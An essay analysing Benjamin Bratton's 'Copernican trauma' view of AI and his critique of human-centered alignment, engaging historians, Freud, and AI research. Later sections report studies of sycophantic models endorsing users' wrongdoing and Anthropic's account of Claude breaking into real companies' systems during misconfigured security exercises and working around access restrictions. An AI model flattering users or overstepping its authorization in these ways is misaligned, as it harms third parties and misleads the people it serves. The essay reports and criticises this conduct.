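# Benjamin Bratton on AI as a "Copernican trauma" and his case against human-centered AI safety

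## Bratton, Antikythera and the idea of a Copernican trauma

Benjamin Bratton is a philosopher of technology at the University of California, San Diego. His best-known book, *The Stack: On Software and Sovereignty* (2016), treats the world's computers, networks and platforms as one accidental megastructure. Since 2022, when he co-wrote an essay on Google's chatbot LaMDA, he has argued that artificial intelligence belongs with the discoveries of Copernicus and Darwin because it takes away a special place that people had assumed was theirs. He concludes that much thinking about AI safety starts from the mistaken premise that humans are the measure of what a machine mind should be. But in *The Five Stages Of AI Grief* (2024), his main statement of the idea, he also writes that there are real risks to find and reduce, and that nothing guarantees a good outcome.

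Most of this work comes from Antikythera, a research program that Bratton directs. Its *Journal for the Philosophy of Planetary Computation* dates the program to 2022. The Berggruen Institute, a Los Angeles think tank that supports work in philosophy and politics, hosts the program and publishes *Noema*, the magazine that ran both the LaMDA essay and the one on grief. The program is named after the Antikythera mechanism, an astronomical calculator from about 200 BCE found in a shipwreck off a Greek island in 1901. Bratton likes that the first known computer was a device for working out where one is. The program's premise, according to the Berggruen Institute's *Antikythera* page, is that technology has advanced faster than theory and philosophy has to catch up. It runs design studios, exhibitions and a journal with MIT Press. It has also launched a venture arm, Antikythera Diffusion, to steer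 capital and talent toward new companies.

Bratton's objections rely on several terms from the AI safety debate. Alignment means making an AI system's behavior and goals fit what people intend or value. Human-centered AI is the view that designers should build AI around human needs, values and control. Bratton treats Stanford University's institute of that name as a prime example of the outlook he rejects. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Bratton objects to alignment as the final standard, but not to everyday alignment. In *A Philosophy of Planetary Computation*, a talk at the Long Now Foundation, a San Francisco organization devoted to very long-term thinking, Bratton (2025) called it unproblematic that a system should do what its user asks and should not make chemical weapons.

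### From Freud's insult to Bratton's trauma

Bratton extends a list that Sigmund Freud drew up to explain why people disliked psychoanalysis. In *Eine Schwierigkeit der Psychoanalyse* ("A Difficulty of Psychoanalysis"), Freud (1917) argued that the obstacle lay more in his readers' feelings than in their understanding. He wrote that everyone reserves some love for themselves, which he called narcissism, and that humanity as a whole has a similar self-love, which scientific research had hurt three times.

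Copernicus delivered the cosmological blow. People had seen the sky turn around them, concluded that the Earth was the fixed center of the universe, and taken that position as a sign that they ruled it. Darwin delivered the biological blow. Humans had denied that animals could reason and had claimed an immortal soul and divine ancestry for themselves, but Darwin and his colleagues showed that humans were animals by descent, in body and in mental disposition. The psychological blow, which Freud ranked as the most painful, came from his own field. The ego believes that it knows everything that happens in the mind and that its orders are carried out. Freud's work with neurotic patients persuaded him that both beliefs are false and that the ego is "not master in its own house".

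Bratton refers to what Freud "called Copernican traumas", but the word "trauma" appears nowhere in *One of the difficulties of psycho-analysis*, Freud (1920). Freud's German word was *Kränkung*, an insult or a slight to someone's pride, and the English translator used "blow", "wounded" and "injury". The slip is minor, but the new word changes the idea. A person can get over an insult by becoming less vain, whereas a trauma calls for mourning, which lets Bratton sort reactions to AI into the stages of grief. He also uses "trauma" for both the distress and the discovery behind it, so he can describe traumas as "priceless accomplishments", in which people work out that the universe does not run the way it looks.

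Freud attributed his critics' resistance to hurt pride and said that his own discipline, psychoanalysis, had dealt the worst blow. Bratton keeps this less comfortable feature of Freud's list by ending his own with computation, the subject of his program.

Bratton adds neuroscience, which he says has pushed belief in a separate, non-material mind into ever more exotic corners; biotechnology, which turns artificial material into life; and AI, which he calls "a Copernican Trauma in the making". Others had extended the list before him. Špelda (2014), in *Kloaka světa* ("The Gutter of the World"), a Czech study of how people valued the Earth's position, notes that the philosopher F. J. Wetz had already counted ecological, sociobiological and neurobiological insults. Others now make the AI comparison too. Boles (2026), in *Is there a philosopher in the house?*, reported on a Harvard panel about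 the "Copernican moment" of the AI age. The series in Antikythera's manifesto, *Everything’s Computer!*, runs from heliocentrism through Darwinism and neuroscience to machine intelligence, and no longer includes psychoanalysis.

Bratton writes that AI shows that intelligence, cognition and even mind are not what they seem or feel like, and are not unique to humans. The first point amounts to Freud's psychological blow, that minds do not see their own workings. The second is not new either, because on Freud's reading Darwin had already ended the human claim to a monopoly on reason. AI adds only the narrower and stranger point that people can make intelligence out of something that was never alive.

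### Seeing from outside

Bratton calls the standpoint he recommends allocentric, meaning seen from outside one's own position. It rests on a bet, as Antikythera puts it, that people learn more about themselves by getting out of their own heads, almost always with the help of some technology, than by reflecting on their inner life. This sets Bratton against phenomenology, the school of philosophy that starts from first-person experience.

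Bratton calls the technologies that make this possible "existential," a term he borrows from the Polish science-fiction writer Stanisław Lem, who distinguished them from instrumental technologies. An instrumental technology matters for what it does. A bulldozer, for example, moves dirt so that cities go up faster. An existential technology, such as the telescope or the microscope, matters for what people find out by using it. The term does not refer to existential risk, and in *After Alignment*, a 2023 lecture that Antikythera published, Bratton said "epistemological" instead, though he added that AI is an existential risk in this sense as well. He holds that computation belongs in both classes. In his account of how existential technologies work, people rely on their model of the world to build a device to see or measure something. If they use the device properly, they find out that the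 model was wrong, and they then have to bring the model and the world back into line.

Climate science is his standard example. Scientists use supercomputers to turn readings from satellites, ocean sensors and ice cores into simulations of the planet's past, present and possible futures. Bratton argues that without these measurements and simulations, nobody could have perceived the change in the climate as a whole. That finding made possible the idea of the Anthropocene, the period in which human activity has transformed the Earth, and with it a new picture of humans as a species that had been remaking a planet by accident. He concludes that people came to think of themselves as planetary agents only after they had measured what they had already done.

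Bratton's climate example is a good one, though it doesn't quite show what he wants. The Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius calculated by hand in 1896 that more carbon dioxide would warm the Earth, so the hypothesis came before computers. Sensors and simulations supplied the measured, dated, planet-wide case for it. Climate science also showed that humans were more powerful than almost anyone had supposed, so it did not diminish them. This is compatible with Bratton's view, because he mostly uses "Copernican" to mean "seen from outside", and an outside view can make humans look more or less important. Freud meant a loss of rank, and Bratton blurs the two meanings whenever he says that a discovery "decenters" us.

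The allocentric standpoint also explains Bratton's long-running argument with Martin Heidegger, the German philosopher who thought that modern technology estranges people from Being, roughly the world as they encounter it before measuring or calculating anything. In 1966 a NASA probe, Lunar Orbiter 1, photographed the Earth from the Moon. As Bratton tells the story, *Der Spiegel* showed the picture to Heidegger, who was horrified and said there was no need for nuclear weapons because the image had already destroyed the world. He meant the world that each person stands in the middle of. Bratton agrees that the photograph destroyed that world, but he is glad it did, because people then knew a little better where they were. In the 2023 lecture he said that Heidegger "has it backwards". In Bratton's view, people get near Being only through this estrangement.

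### Two ideas under one name

In the 2024 essay, the trauma is the discovery that humans are not the only ones who can have intelligence. Bratton ended his January 2025 Long Now talk with a different trauma, which came out of asking what would allow complex intelligence to last for 10,000 years. He argued that such intelligence helps a species in the short run by letting it do things it otherwise could not, but may undermine itself in the long run, a worry he shares with the novelist Arthur C. Clarke. People will mostly have to use artificial means to create the conditions that would prevent this, and they will not be able to control what follows. Bratton called that combination traumatic as an idea, and perhaps "the most important Copernican trauma at hand".

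A reader can accept one of these ideas without the other. Someone who thinks that no machine is really intelligent can reject the 2024 claim and still accept the 2025 one, which would apply equally to a scheme to cool the climate. The 2025 claim, which is about control, is also far less contrarian. Safety researchers have long warned that people may build powerful systems whose consequences they can't control, but they generally see this as a reason for caution, while Bratton sees it as a condition to live with. He told the audience that humans are "doomed to compose their own evolution" and "blessed" never to control it.

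His case against the usual safety framings rests mainly on the claim about intelligence. Laid out in steps, it goes like this:

1. Past discoveries removed humans from a privileged place that they had taken for granted.
2. AI does so again, by showing that intelligence is not theirs alone.
3. So people misread AI when they make human values and human control the standard for it.

In the 2023 lecture, Bratton called ethics and alignment together "necessary but insufficient". He wants AI to adjust to society, but he also wants society to change in response to what it learns from AI.

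Even the mild version of the argument has a gap before its last step. Whether other things can be intelligent is a separate question from what people should build and for whose benefit. Somebody could accept every displacement since Copernicus and still hold that a machine made by humans, to work among humans, should answer to them. Bratton's own example has the same gap. Climate scientists can calculate how much warming a given amount of carbon will cause, but people judge that the warming is bad from their own point of view, on behalf of themselves and other creatures that have to live here.

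### Was Copernicus a demotion?

Historians have disputed the opening step of the argument since the 1930s. Dennis Danielson made the fullest attack in 2001, in an article on what he called "the great Copernican cliché". *The Copernican myths* (Singham, 2007) sets out Danielson's evidence. In Aristotle's physics, heavy matter falls toward the center of the universe, so the Earth sits there, and "down" means toward the center. Heaven lies beyond the outermost sphere. The center is therefore the bottom, and medieval Arabic, Jewish and Christian scholars thought of it as a kind of squalid basement where the muck collected, while Dante put hell at the Earth's core.

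Some of the best evidence comes from people who mention the ranking in passing. Špelda reports that Cardinal Schönberg, writing to Copernicus in 1536 to ask for an account of his system, described the Sun as taking the lowest, and so the central, place in the world. In 1580, Montaigne wrote of humans as lodged in the mud and excrement of the universe, using the Earth's central position as one of his arguments against human pride.

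On this scale of values, Copernicus promoted the Earth by moving it from the lowest place to a position among the planets. Galileo knew the old ranking well and, according to *A Persistent Myth* (Stoffel 2022), used it to make the Earth-centered system look bad and the new one look good. Stoffel also points out that Copernicus thought the world was created for humankind. Danielson dates the first appearance of the demotion story to about 1650, after astronomers had accepted the new system. By then the center, now occupied by the Sun, was considered the best place, and writers assumed that people in the Middle Ages had seen it the same way.

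Stoffel acknowledges, however, that the Earth's stillness was a source of pride in the old system, even though its position was not. The Earth rested while the heavens revolved around it and supplied its needs, and many believers in that system took this as confirmation that the cosmos existed for human beings. He also grants that later generations, who had absorbed the new ranking, really were humiliated. Other losses were theological and had little to do with rank. Thomas Kuhn, whom Singham quotes at length, asked how, if the Earth was one of six planets and the others had inhabitants, those people could descend from Adam or know of a Savior.

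So people did eventually feel some hurt. Freud was more accurate about this than many who repeat him. He knew that Aristarchus of Samos had proposed in the third century BCE that the Earth moves around the Sun. He dated the blow to the time when Copernicus's discovery won general recognition, but he was wrong about what people had felt before then.

Bratton's cycle, in which a device overturns the model behind it, may well describe some discoveries, but it does not describe the Copernican one, which he names the whole series after. He told the Long Now audience to consider the telescope's role for Galileo and "ultimately for the deduction of heliocentrism". But Copernicus published in 1543, and Galileo first turned a telescope on the sky in 1609. The Copernican system was about as cumbersome as Ptolemy's and no more accurate; it appealed early on because it explained more naturally why planets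 such as Mars seem to zigzag. Kepler worked out elliptical orbits from naked-eye observations by Tycho Brahe, who thought the Earth stood still. Theory also came before the instrument in Bratton's own account of black holes, where the worldwide array of telescopes came long after the mathematics, and in climate science if one starts from Arrhenius.

Even if the history is wrong, the lesson about appearances holds. The Earth moves though it does not feel as if it does, whatever anyone in 1500 thought of the center of the universe. If Bratton needs only the point that strong intuitions about our own situation have been wrong before, the Copernican case still supports it.

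The lesson about wounded pride is much weaker. Much of the early resistance came from astronomers and physicists with excellent reasons. If the Earth moved, they could no longer explain why things fall down, or why a stone throught straight up lands where it started. They resisted because they had lost the solutions to a whole class of problems, not because they were grieving, and the new system had no firm footing until Newton, nearly a century and a half later. A critic who doubts that today's AI is intelligent in Bratton's sense might resemble an offended believer or a sixteenth-century physicist with an unanswered question, and the analogy gives no way of telling which.

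One correction to this history helps Bratton. Špelda argues that ancient and medieval thinkers based human dignity on the capacity to think, understand and choose freely, not on location, and that Christians added likeness to God. Stoffel finds that even the demotion story offered a consolation, since humans had lost the center but had proved the power of their reason by seeing through appearances, which was the more flattering distinction. If that is right, Copernicus left the main basis for human privilege intact, or even strengthened it, while a machine that reasons would challenge it directly. AI would then be a bigger event than Bratton's series of displacements suggests. It would also have less precedent, so the earlier ones would be little guide to how this one will go, and Bratton's case would depend almost entirely on whether what the machines do is intelligence.

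## "The Model Is the Message": judging machine intelligence without a human standard

In June 2022 news broke that Google had put an engineer, Blake Lemoine, on leave. He had published transcripts of his conversations with LaMDA, a chatbot the company was developing, and claimed it was conscious, sentient and a person. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a Google vice president, had helped evaluate those claims. The next month he and Bratton published "The Model Is the Message" in reply. It remains the fullest support for the second step of Bratton's argument, that AI shows intelligence is not unique to humans.

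In *The Model Is The Message*, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas agree with most observers that Lemoine was wrong, without ruling out that the machine was intelligent in some way. They attribute his conclusion to "motivated anthropomorphic projection", meaning that he saw a person in the machine because he wanted to. They distinguish intelligence, consciousness and sentience, which Lemoine had conflated. A system could be intelligent without being conscious, they write, or sentient only in the thin sense that it senses outside information and acts on it. They also think that none of these terms is much use when people define it by the human case, because that settles the question before anyone has looked at the machine.

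### Mind modeling

Engineers had tuned LaMDA on examples of good and bad exchanges to favor answers that were specific, sensible, factual and consistent. It composed each reply from an opening prompt and the conversation so far, so its personality came mostly from the prompt and whoever was talking to it. Bratton and Agüera y Arcas write, "It is no one but whomever it thinks you want it to be." When Lemoine asked about its hopes and fears and whether it approved of its situation at Google, it gave answers that fit his questions.

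An obvious comparison is ELIZA, a 1966 program by the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum that played a psychotherapist by turning people's phrases into questions. Some users felt that it understood them. Bratton and Agüera y Arcas accept that Lemoine was projecting, as those users were, but they think LaMDA differed from ELIZA because ELIZA followed a script, while LaMDA made up new sentences and attitudes as it went along. They argue that LaMDA had to keep track of what Lemoine took it to be in order to tell him exactly what he wanted to hear. They call this mind modeling, which means forming a picture of how one appears in another mind and acting on it. Predators, prey and people in negotiations all do it.

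Bratton and Agüera y Arcas then cite the Princeton neuroscientist Michael Graziano. In their summary of his theory, minds first became good at modeling other minds and later turned the same ability on themselves, which produced consciousness. They argue that if consciousness grew out of mind modeling, and a machine is doing something like mind modeling, then the line between things that have minds and things that don't is harder to draw than Lemoine's critics assumed. They don't claim that LaMDA had turned this ability on itself.

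The transcripts support less than this. A system trained on a lot of human dialogue will tend to give the answers that leading questions suggest, because people in such conversations usually do. Nobody can tell from the replies alone whether LaMDA also represented how Lemoine saw it. Finding out would require an experiment in which what the user types differs from what the user believes, and Bratton and Agüera y Arcas describe no such experiment. The contrast with ELIZA still holds, since no programmer wrote LaMDA's lines. The link to consciousness depends on a contested theory as well as on the doubtful reading of the transcripts.

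The better evidence in "The Model Is the Message" is the sentence "the bowling ball can't fit in the suitcase because it's too big." A small child knows that "it" is the ball. Older language programs struggled with such sentences because the grammar allows either reading, and the right one depends on knowing about balls and suitcases. Large language models trained only on text do surprisingly well at many of these puzzles because people's writing contains so much of that knowledge. So a system that models language well has to model a good deal of the world too. People can score this ability regardless of how they feel about the chatbot.

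Bratton and Agüera y Arcas also think critics of AI keep making a mistake they call premature ontologization, which is concluding that a technology's first or most visible use shows what it essentially is. Someone who demonstrates that a chatbot invents facts has shown what that chatbot does. To draw a conclusion about what AI is, the critic needs a further argument that accounts for translation, drug modeling and the other uses that don't fit. This warning was good advice in 2022, when many confident claims about the limits of language models were outdated within a year or two. It also applies to enthusiasts, including Bratton when he presents a few years of language models as a phase in the evolution of the planet.

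### Talking machines in large numbers

"The Model Is the Message" lists seven problems with machine language: talking machines may outnumber people; models may train on text that other models wrote; users see persons and messages that aren't there; nobody can be sure whether a pattern an AI finds is real; people and machines may blend too much for a clear ban on impersonation to work; the training data covers a narrow slice of human language; and large models use a lot of energy. In response to the last two, the paper argues for even larger models, trained on everything, and says the benefits far outweigh the energy used. Readers may reasonably discount that judgment a little, since one of the two authors was a Google executive.

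Bratton and Agüera y Arcas also worried about models trained on the output of other models, a problem they named after the ouroboros, the snake that eats its own tail. They feared that such models would become narrow or homogeneous, or would amplify their biases, and wondered whether people would have to label machine text, or even human text, to tell the two apart. The problem has since become a research field. In 2024 Ilia Shumailov and colleagues reported in *Nature* that when each model was trained on the output of the one before, rare material disappeared first and the text eventually degenerated, an effect they called model collapse.

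Later results are mixed. In *Strong Model Collapse* (2025), Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues proved that, in a simplified statistical setting, even a small share of synthetic data can stop a larger training set from improving performance. In *Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025), Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues counted eight definitions of collapse in the literature. They argued that several of the worst scenarios rely on unrealistic conditions and are easy to avoid, for instance by adding synthetic data to the human data instead of replacing the human data with it. Models have also kept improving through 2026, although the web holds far more machine-written text than it did in 2022. That counts against a general collapse, but it doesn't settle the milder worry that models' output is becoming more alike, because a model can get better at mathematics while its prose grows more uniform.

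Bratton's claims about machines outnumbering people have grown since 2022. That year, he and Agüera y Arcas imagined billions of small AIs in chips, all using human language. With ten machine speakers for every person, or 100,000, languages might begin to change among the machines, and people might lose some of their ability to shape the world through language. In a 2024 lecture published by Antikythera, Bratton predicted that some 80 billion non-human speakers would soon join the 8 billion human ones. He also told a story about industrial robots at Sony whose shared language changed so fast that researchers could not follow it within 72 hours. At the Long Now Foundation in 2025, he used the same figure of 80 billion for "human-level minds". By July 2026 he was asking audiences to imagine a trillion of them, according to Antikythera's *Agentworld x The Superdark Factory* (2026).

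A talking doorbell adds to the number of speakers but not to the number of human-level minds. "The Model Is the Message" (2022) also predicts that the world will need only a few underlying models, a complication that Bratton's later figures leave out. If a trillion agents run on a handful of models, they might be closer to a handful of minds holding a trillion conversations than to a trillion minds, which would strengthen the worry about sameness.

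### Discovery, and how brains work

Bratton has added two claims since 2022. The first is that "computation was discovered as much as it was invented," and that the machines people build are crude approximations of something nature already does. The second, about intelligence, is more careful. In the essay on grief, he asks how far training machines on language is a new technique, and how far it is the discovery of "a generic quality of intelligence" that was going to work for whoever tried it first. He plainly leans toward discovery. At the Long Now Foundation, he pointed out that DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had bet heavily on games, but language turned out to be what worked. He took this as a sign that language had been storing intelligence.

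People invented the airplane but not the lift that holds it up, which birds had been using for millions of years. If intelligence is like lift, humans have one way of getting it and there can be others, as Bratton's second step requires. But engineers have a theory of lift that covers both birds and airplanes, and nobody has a comparable theory of intelligence. Until someone does, the claim that brains and language models draw on the same thing is a promising guess.

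In the 2023 lecture published by Antikythera, Bratton also distinguished a shallow resemblance between AI and people from a deep one. The resemblance is shallow when a machine presents itself as thinking in the way people imagine they think, and deep when it works as brains work, even though thinking doesn't feel like that from the inside. He gave two examples of deep resemblance. Research on how AI systems detect edges in images had led scientists to a previously unidentified mechanism in the human brain that does much the same job. And transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, constantly predict what comes next, as biological neurons do.

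The first example is the right kind of evidence because it links one specific mechanism to another, though Bratton mentions it only in passing. The second is too loose to be strong evidence, since weather models also predict what comes next.

### Bodies and parrots

Bratton uses these ideas in most of his answers to people who deny that machines are intelligent, which he classes as a stage of grief. One such denial goes back to the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who argued that intelligence depends on having a body. Bratton replies that critics of this type list the differences between a person and a machine and then treat the list as a measure of how stupid the machine is. They object that AI can't write a great opera, he says, but they can't write one either and still consider themselves intelligent.

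This is fair against the crude version, but Dreyfus made the better point that a creature with a body has needs, so some things matter to it and others don't. In the 2024 lecture Bratton took bodies more seriously and suggested that AI may have one in the form of a whole city or landscape, full of sensors and machines. Such a body might be enough for perception, but it doesn't answer Dreyfus's point, since a network of traffic cameras has no needs. The practical side of the dispute has been settled, however, because models without bodies now do mathematics and programming at a very high level.

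The other denial comes from Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues, who in 2021 described language models as "stochastic parrots", systems that string words together by probability without reference to meaning. Bender has not softened her position. In *The AI Con* (2025), quoted in Voices of VR's *Socratic Dialogue on the Future of AI XR* (2026), she and Alex Hanna call "AI" a marketing term for technologies that sell better if buyers think they resemble people.

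Bratton replies that calling AI "just statistics" is like calling a symphony just sound waves. He also argues that prediction from patterns is a large part of what psychologists and neuroscientists, from William James to Karl Friston, have meant by intelligence, so "you are a stochastic parrot, after all." He adds that real parrots are clever. The symphony comparison shows less than he wants, because traffic noise is also sound waves, and telling the two apart requires some other test. For skills such as reading the bowling-ball sentence, performance can be that test. It is harder to tell whether the words mean anything to the system that produces them, which is the question Bender and her colleagues were asking.

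### Who is responsible, and whose intelligence is it?

Bratton had been making a version of this case since "Outing A.I.", a 2015 article in *The New York Times*, which he expanded for Matteo Pasquinelli's collection *Alleys of Your Mind*. There he complained that people had turned Alan Turing's test, in which a computer tries to pass for a human, into a requirement for counting as intelligent. He compared this to judging an airplane by whether it can fool birds. As an example of the harm such standards do, he argued that philosophers for centuries failed to acknowledge the minds of whales and dolphins, and the agony that people caused them, because their language isn't like ours.

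The rhetorician Dale Carrico answered within days in *Artificial Intelligence as Alien Intelligence*, which the journal *boundary 2* later published online. He agreed that people had used narrow ideas of intelligence to justify cruelty to animals and to each other. But he thought Bratton had rescued a failed research program "simply by declaring victory", since Bratton's examples of AI already at work included Siri and Amazon's recommendations. Bratton had told readers to stop imagining machines that hate us and to worry about machines that don't notice us. Carrico asked why anyone who no longer attributed malice to a machine should attribute indifference to it. A runaway bulldozer is dangerous, but attributing a mind to it doesn't help anyone understand the danger.

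Carrico was probably right about Siri. He is wrong about today's systems, because users predict them better by asking what the systems are trying to do, which is not true of a bulldozer. His political objection still holds, however capable the machines become. He argued that talk of alien intelligence draws attention away from the people who write, fund and deploy the software, just as describing legislation as a creature with a will of its own would draw attention away from the lobbyists. This objection doesn't contradict Bratton's claim about intelligence, because a company can be fully responsible for an intelligent system.

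A more recent challenge comes from *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025), a *Science* paper by a political scientist, a psychologist, a statistician and a sociologist. It compares language models to writing, print, markets and bureaucracies. A market price condenses a vast amount of information about who has what and who wants what into one usable number, losing most of the detail. A language model does something similar with text. A person who asks a chatbot for help with a cover letter is indirectly drawing on what thousands of earlier applicants wrote. Farrell and colleagues think this could make AI as important as print, but they deny that it makes the models intelligent agents, which would have to act in a changing world, revise their picture of it and set themselves new goals. They also think that scaling up the models won't change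 this, and that models make things up because they have no conception of truth and falsity.

Much of that denial quickly became outdated. By late 2026, companies run large models as agents that work through long software projects, test what they have written and change their plans when it fails. Models also produce mathematical proofs that a computer can check line by line. Farrell and colleagues could still say that scale alone didn't do this, since developers added further training and tools, that the proof checker supplies the standard of truth, and that people still set most of the goals. Those points are reasonable, but they are much more modest claims than comparing the models to library catalogs.

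The comparison with culture still holds, and Bratton partly agrees with it. He too says that intelligence exists less in single brains than in the structures of communication between them, above all in language. Farrell and colleagues see a model built from that shared language as a new way for people to use each other's knowledge, while Bratton sees it as intelligence that never belonged to individual people. But the language still came from humans. If the models are clever mainly because billions of people wrote things down, AI is weaker evidence that intelligence is generic than it would be if someone had built it without human text, and this somewhat weakens Bratton's second step.

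Better performance will not settle whether an AI experiences anything. Bratton and Agüera y Arcas describe a man drowning in a lake while others watch from the shore, and suggest that an AI may be like the watchers, who understand water in many ways but not in the way he does. This is compatible with Bratton's claim about intelligence, because the watchers can still know a great deal. But it seriously limits what else the claim can show. Nothing in AI so far has undermined the view that humans are special because they feel things, not because they solve problems.

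## Bratton's case against aligning AI with human values

The third step of Bratton's argument is that people misread AI when they make human values the standard for it. He argued for this at length in Antikythera's *After Alignment* (2023), a lecture he gave that June at Central Saint Martins, a London art school. He began with two groups who worry about AI for what look like opposite reasons. His argument runs roughly like this:

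1. AI ethics, in its popular version, holds that AI mirrors the societies that make it, including their prejudices and inequalities, and that this makes it dangerous.
2. The popular version of alignment holds that AI is dangerous because it is so unlike us, and that people must tie it to human values.
3. AI can't be dangerous both for being like us and for being unlike us, unless people say much more carefully what they mean by alignment.
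4. Both groups make the same mistake, which is to take humans as the model of what AI is or ought to be.
5. AI does reflect human culture, but it is also more than a reflection, and it will reveal things that our culture has not absorbed.
6. So culture will have to adjust to AI, as well as AI to culture.

Bratton calls the shared mistake reflectionism. He admitted in the lecture that his description of it was a cartoon and fit pundits better than serious researchers. He also said that AI ethics had surely prevented a lot of horrible things and that alignment researchers had contributed some of the core techniques behind today's models.

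### Like us and unlike us

The two worries don't really conflict. A language model can absorb the prejudices in its training text and still lack the sympathy, or the fear of punishment, that keeps most prejudiced people from doing much damage. Bratton partly concedes this when he says that both claims can hold if people qualify them enough. But they need very little qualifying, since it is enough to say which human traits a system has copied and which it lacks.

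It's also doubtful that either group believes in reflectionism. A critic who shows that a hiring system has learned an employer's bias usually wants the system to resemble the employer less. A safety researcher can want a machine to be reliable without wanting it to be like a person. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argued that AIs with alien motivations can still follow instructions safely in the situations that matter. He thinks alien motivations would be a serious problem in a system built to pursue long-term goals as hard as it can, but he doesn't think developers need to build systems like that.

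Bratton's complaint applies to people who picture the ideal AI as an ideal person, but not to everyone who works on alignment. His argument needs more than the supposed contradiction to support it.

### Two senses of alignment

Bratton distinguishes two senses of "alignment." In the lecture text that Antikythera published, lower-case alignment means getting a system to do what people intend, so that it works. Bratton accepts this as a practical matter. Upper-case Alignment makes human values the guide for AI's long-term development, and he calls this "an inadequate grounding." He prefers to say that humans should "orient" AI toward viable futures for the planet, and he thinks that making AI resemble, admire or obey humans won't achieve this.

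At the Long Now Foundation, Bratton gave his reason more bluntly. He said that much of the discussion relies on a naive picture of what people need and value, and assumes that things will work out if machines simply amplify it. "Have you ever met humans?" he asked. This is a good argument against training machines to copy human behavior, but a weaker one against aligning them with human values, because people often fail to live up to what they value. Anyone who is disappointed by how humans behave is judging them by some standard, most likely a human one.

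In the same talk he described a grid with more or less alignment on one axis and good or bad results on the other. He said people are familiar with the idea that more alignment is good and less is bad, and he wanted to explore the other two combinations. Of the examples below, only the slot machine is his.

| | Good result | Bad result |
|---|---|---|
| **More alignment** | An assistant translates a letter accurately, as its user asked | A slot machine gives a gambler another turn, and then another |
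| **Less alignment** | A Go program plays a move that experts take for a mistake, and players learn from it | An agent doing a security exercise breaks into a real company's systems |

Bratton called the slot machine arguably the pinnacle of human-centered design, because it does exactly what its user wants. He calls the general problem alignment overfitting, and told the audience that it is "kind of the real risk". In machine learning, a model overfits when it matches its training examples so closely, including their accidental features, that it does worse on new ones. By analogy, an AI overfits when it matches people's existing wishes so closely that doing so causes harm.

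But the gambler also wants to keep the rent money, and the casino chose to serve the other wish with its slot machine. The comparison to overfitting also weakens Bratton's case. Someone who discovers that a model has overfitted still wants to predict the same thing, and tries to get closer to the real pattern behind the examples. If flattering or addictive machines are a case of overfitting, the obvious remedy is to fit them to what people want on reflection, which is still alignment.

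Bratton uses "productive disalignment" to mean a departure from what people expect that turns out well. The Go program in the table is DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. In the second game it made a move that commentators first took for an error, and professional players have studied it ever since. The move went against human taste but served exactly the goal its designers had set, which was to win, so by Bratton's own definitions AlphaGo was perfectly aligned in the lower-case sense.

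His own examples are looser. One is that research into animal and plant minds has grown at the same time as AI. Another is a cascade in which cheap energy leads to cheap computing, then to cheap intelligence, and then back to cheaper energy. These would be welcome surprises, but neither involves a machine departing from what people asked of it. Bratton doesn't give a clear example of a system that benefited its makers by going against their considered aims.

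### The evidence on flattery

Bratton offered no data on overfitting, but psychologists and computer scientists have since collected some. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied sycophancy, models' tendency to flatter users and agree with them too much. They gave 11 leading models thousands of descriptions of things people had done or were thinking of doing, and the models endorsed the behavior 49% more often than people did. The descriptions included 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong in a dispute. The researchers chose only posts whose writers the forum's users had judged to be in the wrong, and the models sided with the writer in 51% of them.

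They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. About two-thirds of the participants imagined themselves in a dispute and read a reply that either flattered them or didn't. The other 800 discussed a conflict from their own lives in an eight-turn chat with a model that the researchers had set up to be flattering or not. After the live chat, people who had talked to the flattering model rated themselves about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to apologize or make amends. The effects were larger in the imagined disputes. Participants still trusted the flattering model more and were more inclined to use it again. Believing that the reply came from a person rather than a machine made no significant difference to their judgments.

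In an earlier version of the paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) noted that because developers train models toward what users immediately like, users' approval of flattery can make the next model more flattering. This is very close to what Bratton means by overfitting, which he described before these results came out.

The experiments measured what people said they would do, not whether they apologized, and the models, which included GPT-4o, are now old. Still, I would be surprised if the basic finding depended on either, since people like agreement from other people too. But the study doesn't support Bratton's wider conclusion. The researchers counted the flattery as harmful because it made people less willing to take responsibility and repair their relationships. In the imagined disputes, the better reply was the one that agreed with the human consensus. The study therefore corrected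 for fitting one human wish too closely by using a different human standard.

### Agents that went too far

In September 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published evidence for the other bad square. It assessed four incidents in which Claude had broken into other organizations' real systems during cybersecurity exercises. Claude had been given a fictional target and told it had no internet access, but the tests were misconfigured and it did. The instructions didn't specify which systems were off limits.

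In one incident, the model recognized that the company it was attacking was real but continued, because the company shared a name with the fictional target and the model assumed the exercise covered it. When the researchers reran parts of that episode with added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, the model went ahead much less often. Anthropic concluded that the models had shown bias in reasoning about whether their surroundings were real and had pursued the task recklessly. It found no sign that they had goals of their own beyond the task.

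The company thinks such behavior is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to attack anything. But Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes milder overstepping elsewhere, including cases in which Claude worked around restrictions to reach data that required a fee, with minimal real-world effect.

Bratton's position doesn't excuse any of this, since he accepts that systems should do what people intend. But the incidents make it hard to agree that overfitting is the real risk, which implies that the older worry is more or less under control. They also blur his distinction between the two senses of alignment. A locksmith hired to test a shop's lock knows without being told not to try the neighbors' doors. A model needs similar background understanding to do what people ask without hurting someone, so even lower-case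 alignment requires a fair amount of human values.

It isn't obvious where the incidents belong on the grid, either. The models pursued the task too hard and gave too little weight to what the people running the exercise wanted. The slot machine has a similar fault, since it serves the wish to play but not the wish to stop. "More" and "less" alignment don't mean much without specifying what the AI is aligned with, and most of Bratton's argument about overfitting could be restated as an objection to aligning AI with the wrong thing.

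### Two-way alignment

Bratton proposes that alignment should run in both directions, with AI aligning with "culture's wisdom" and culture aligning with what AI reveals. Researchers in Antikythera's design studio coined the term "epistemic overhang" for cases where an AI can discover things that human science has trouble modeling or absorbing. Bratton thinks this gap is the deeper reason to have an AI, though most people would treat it as a fault.

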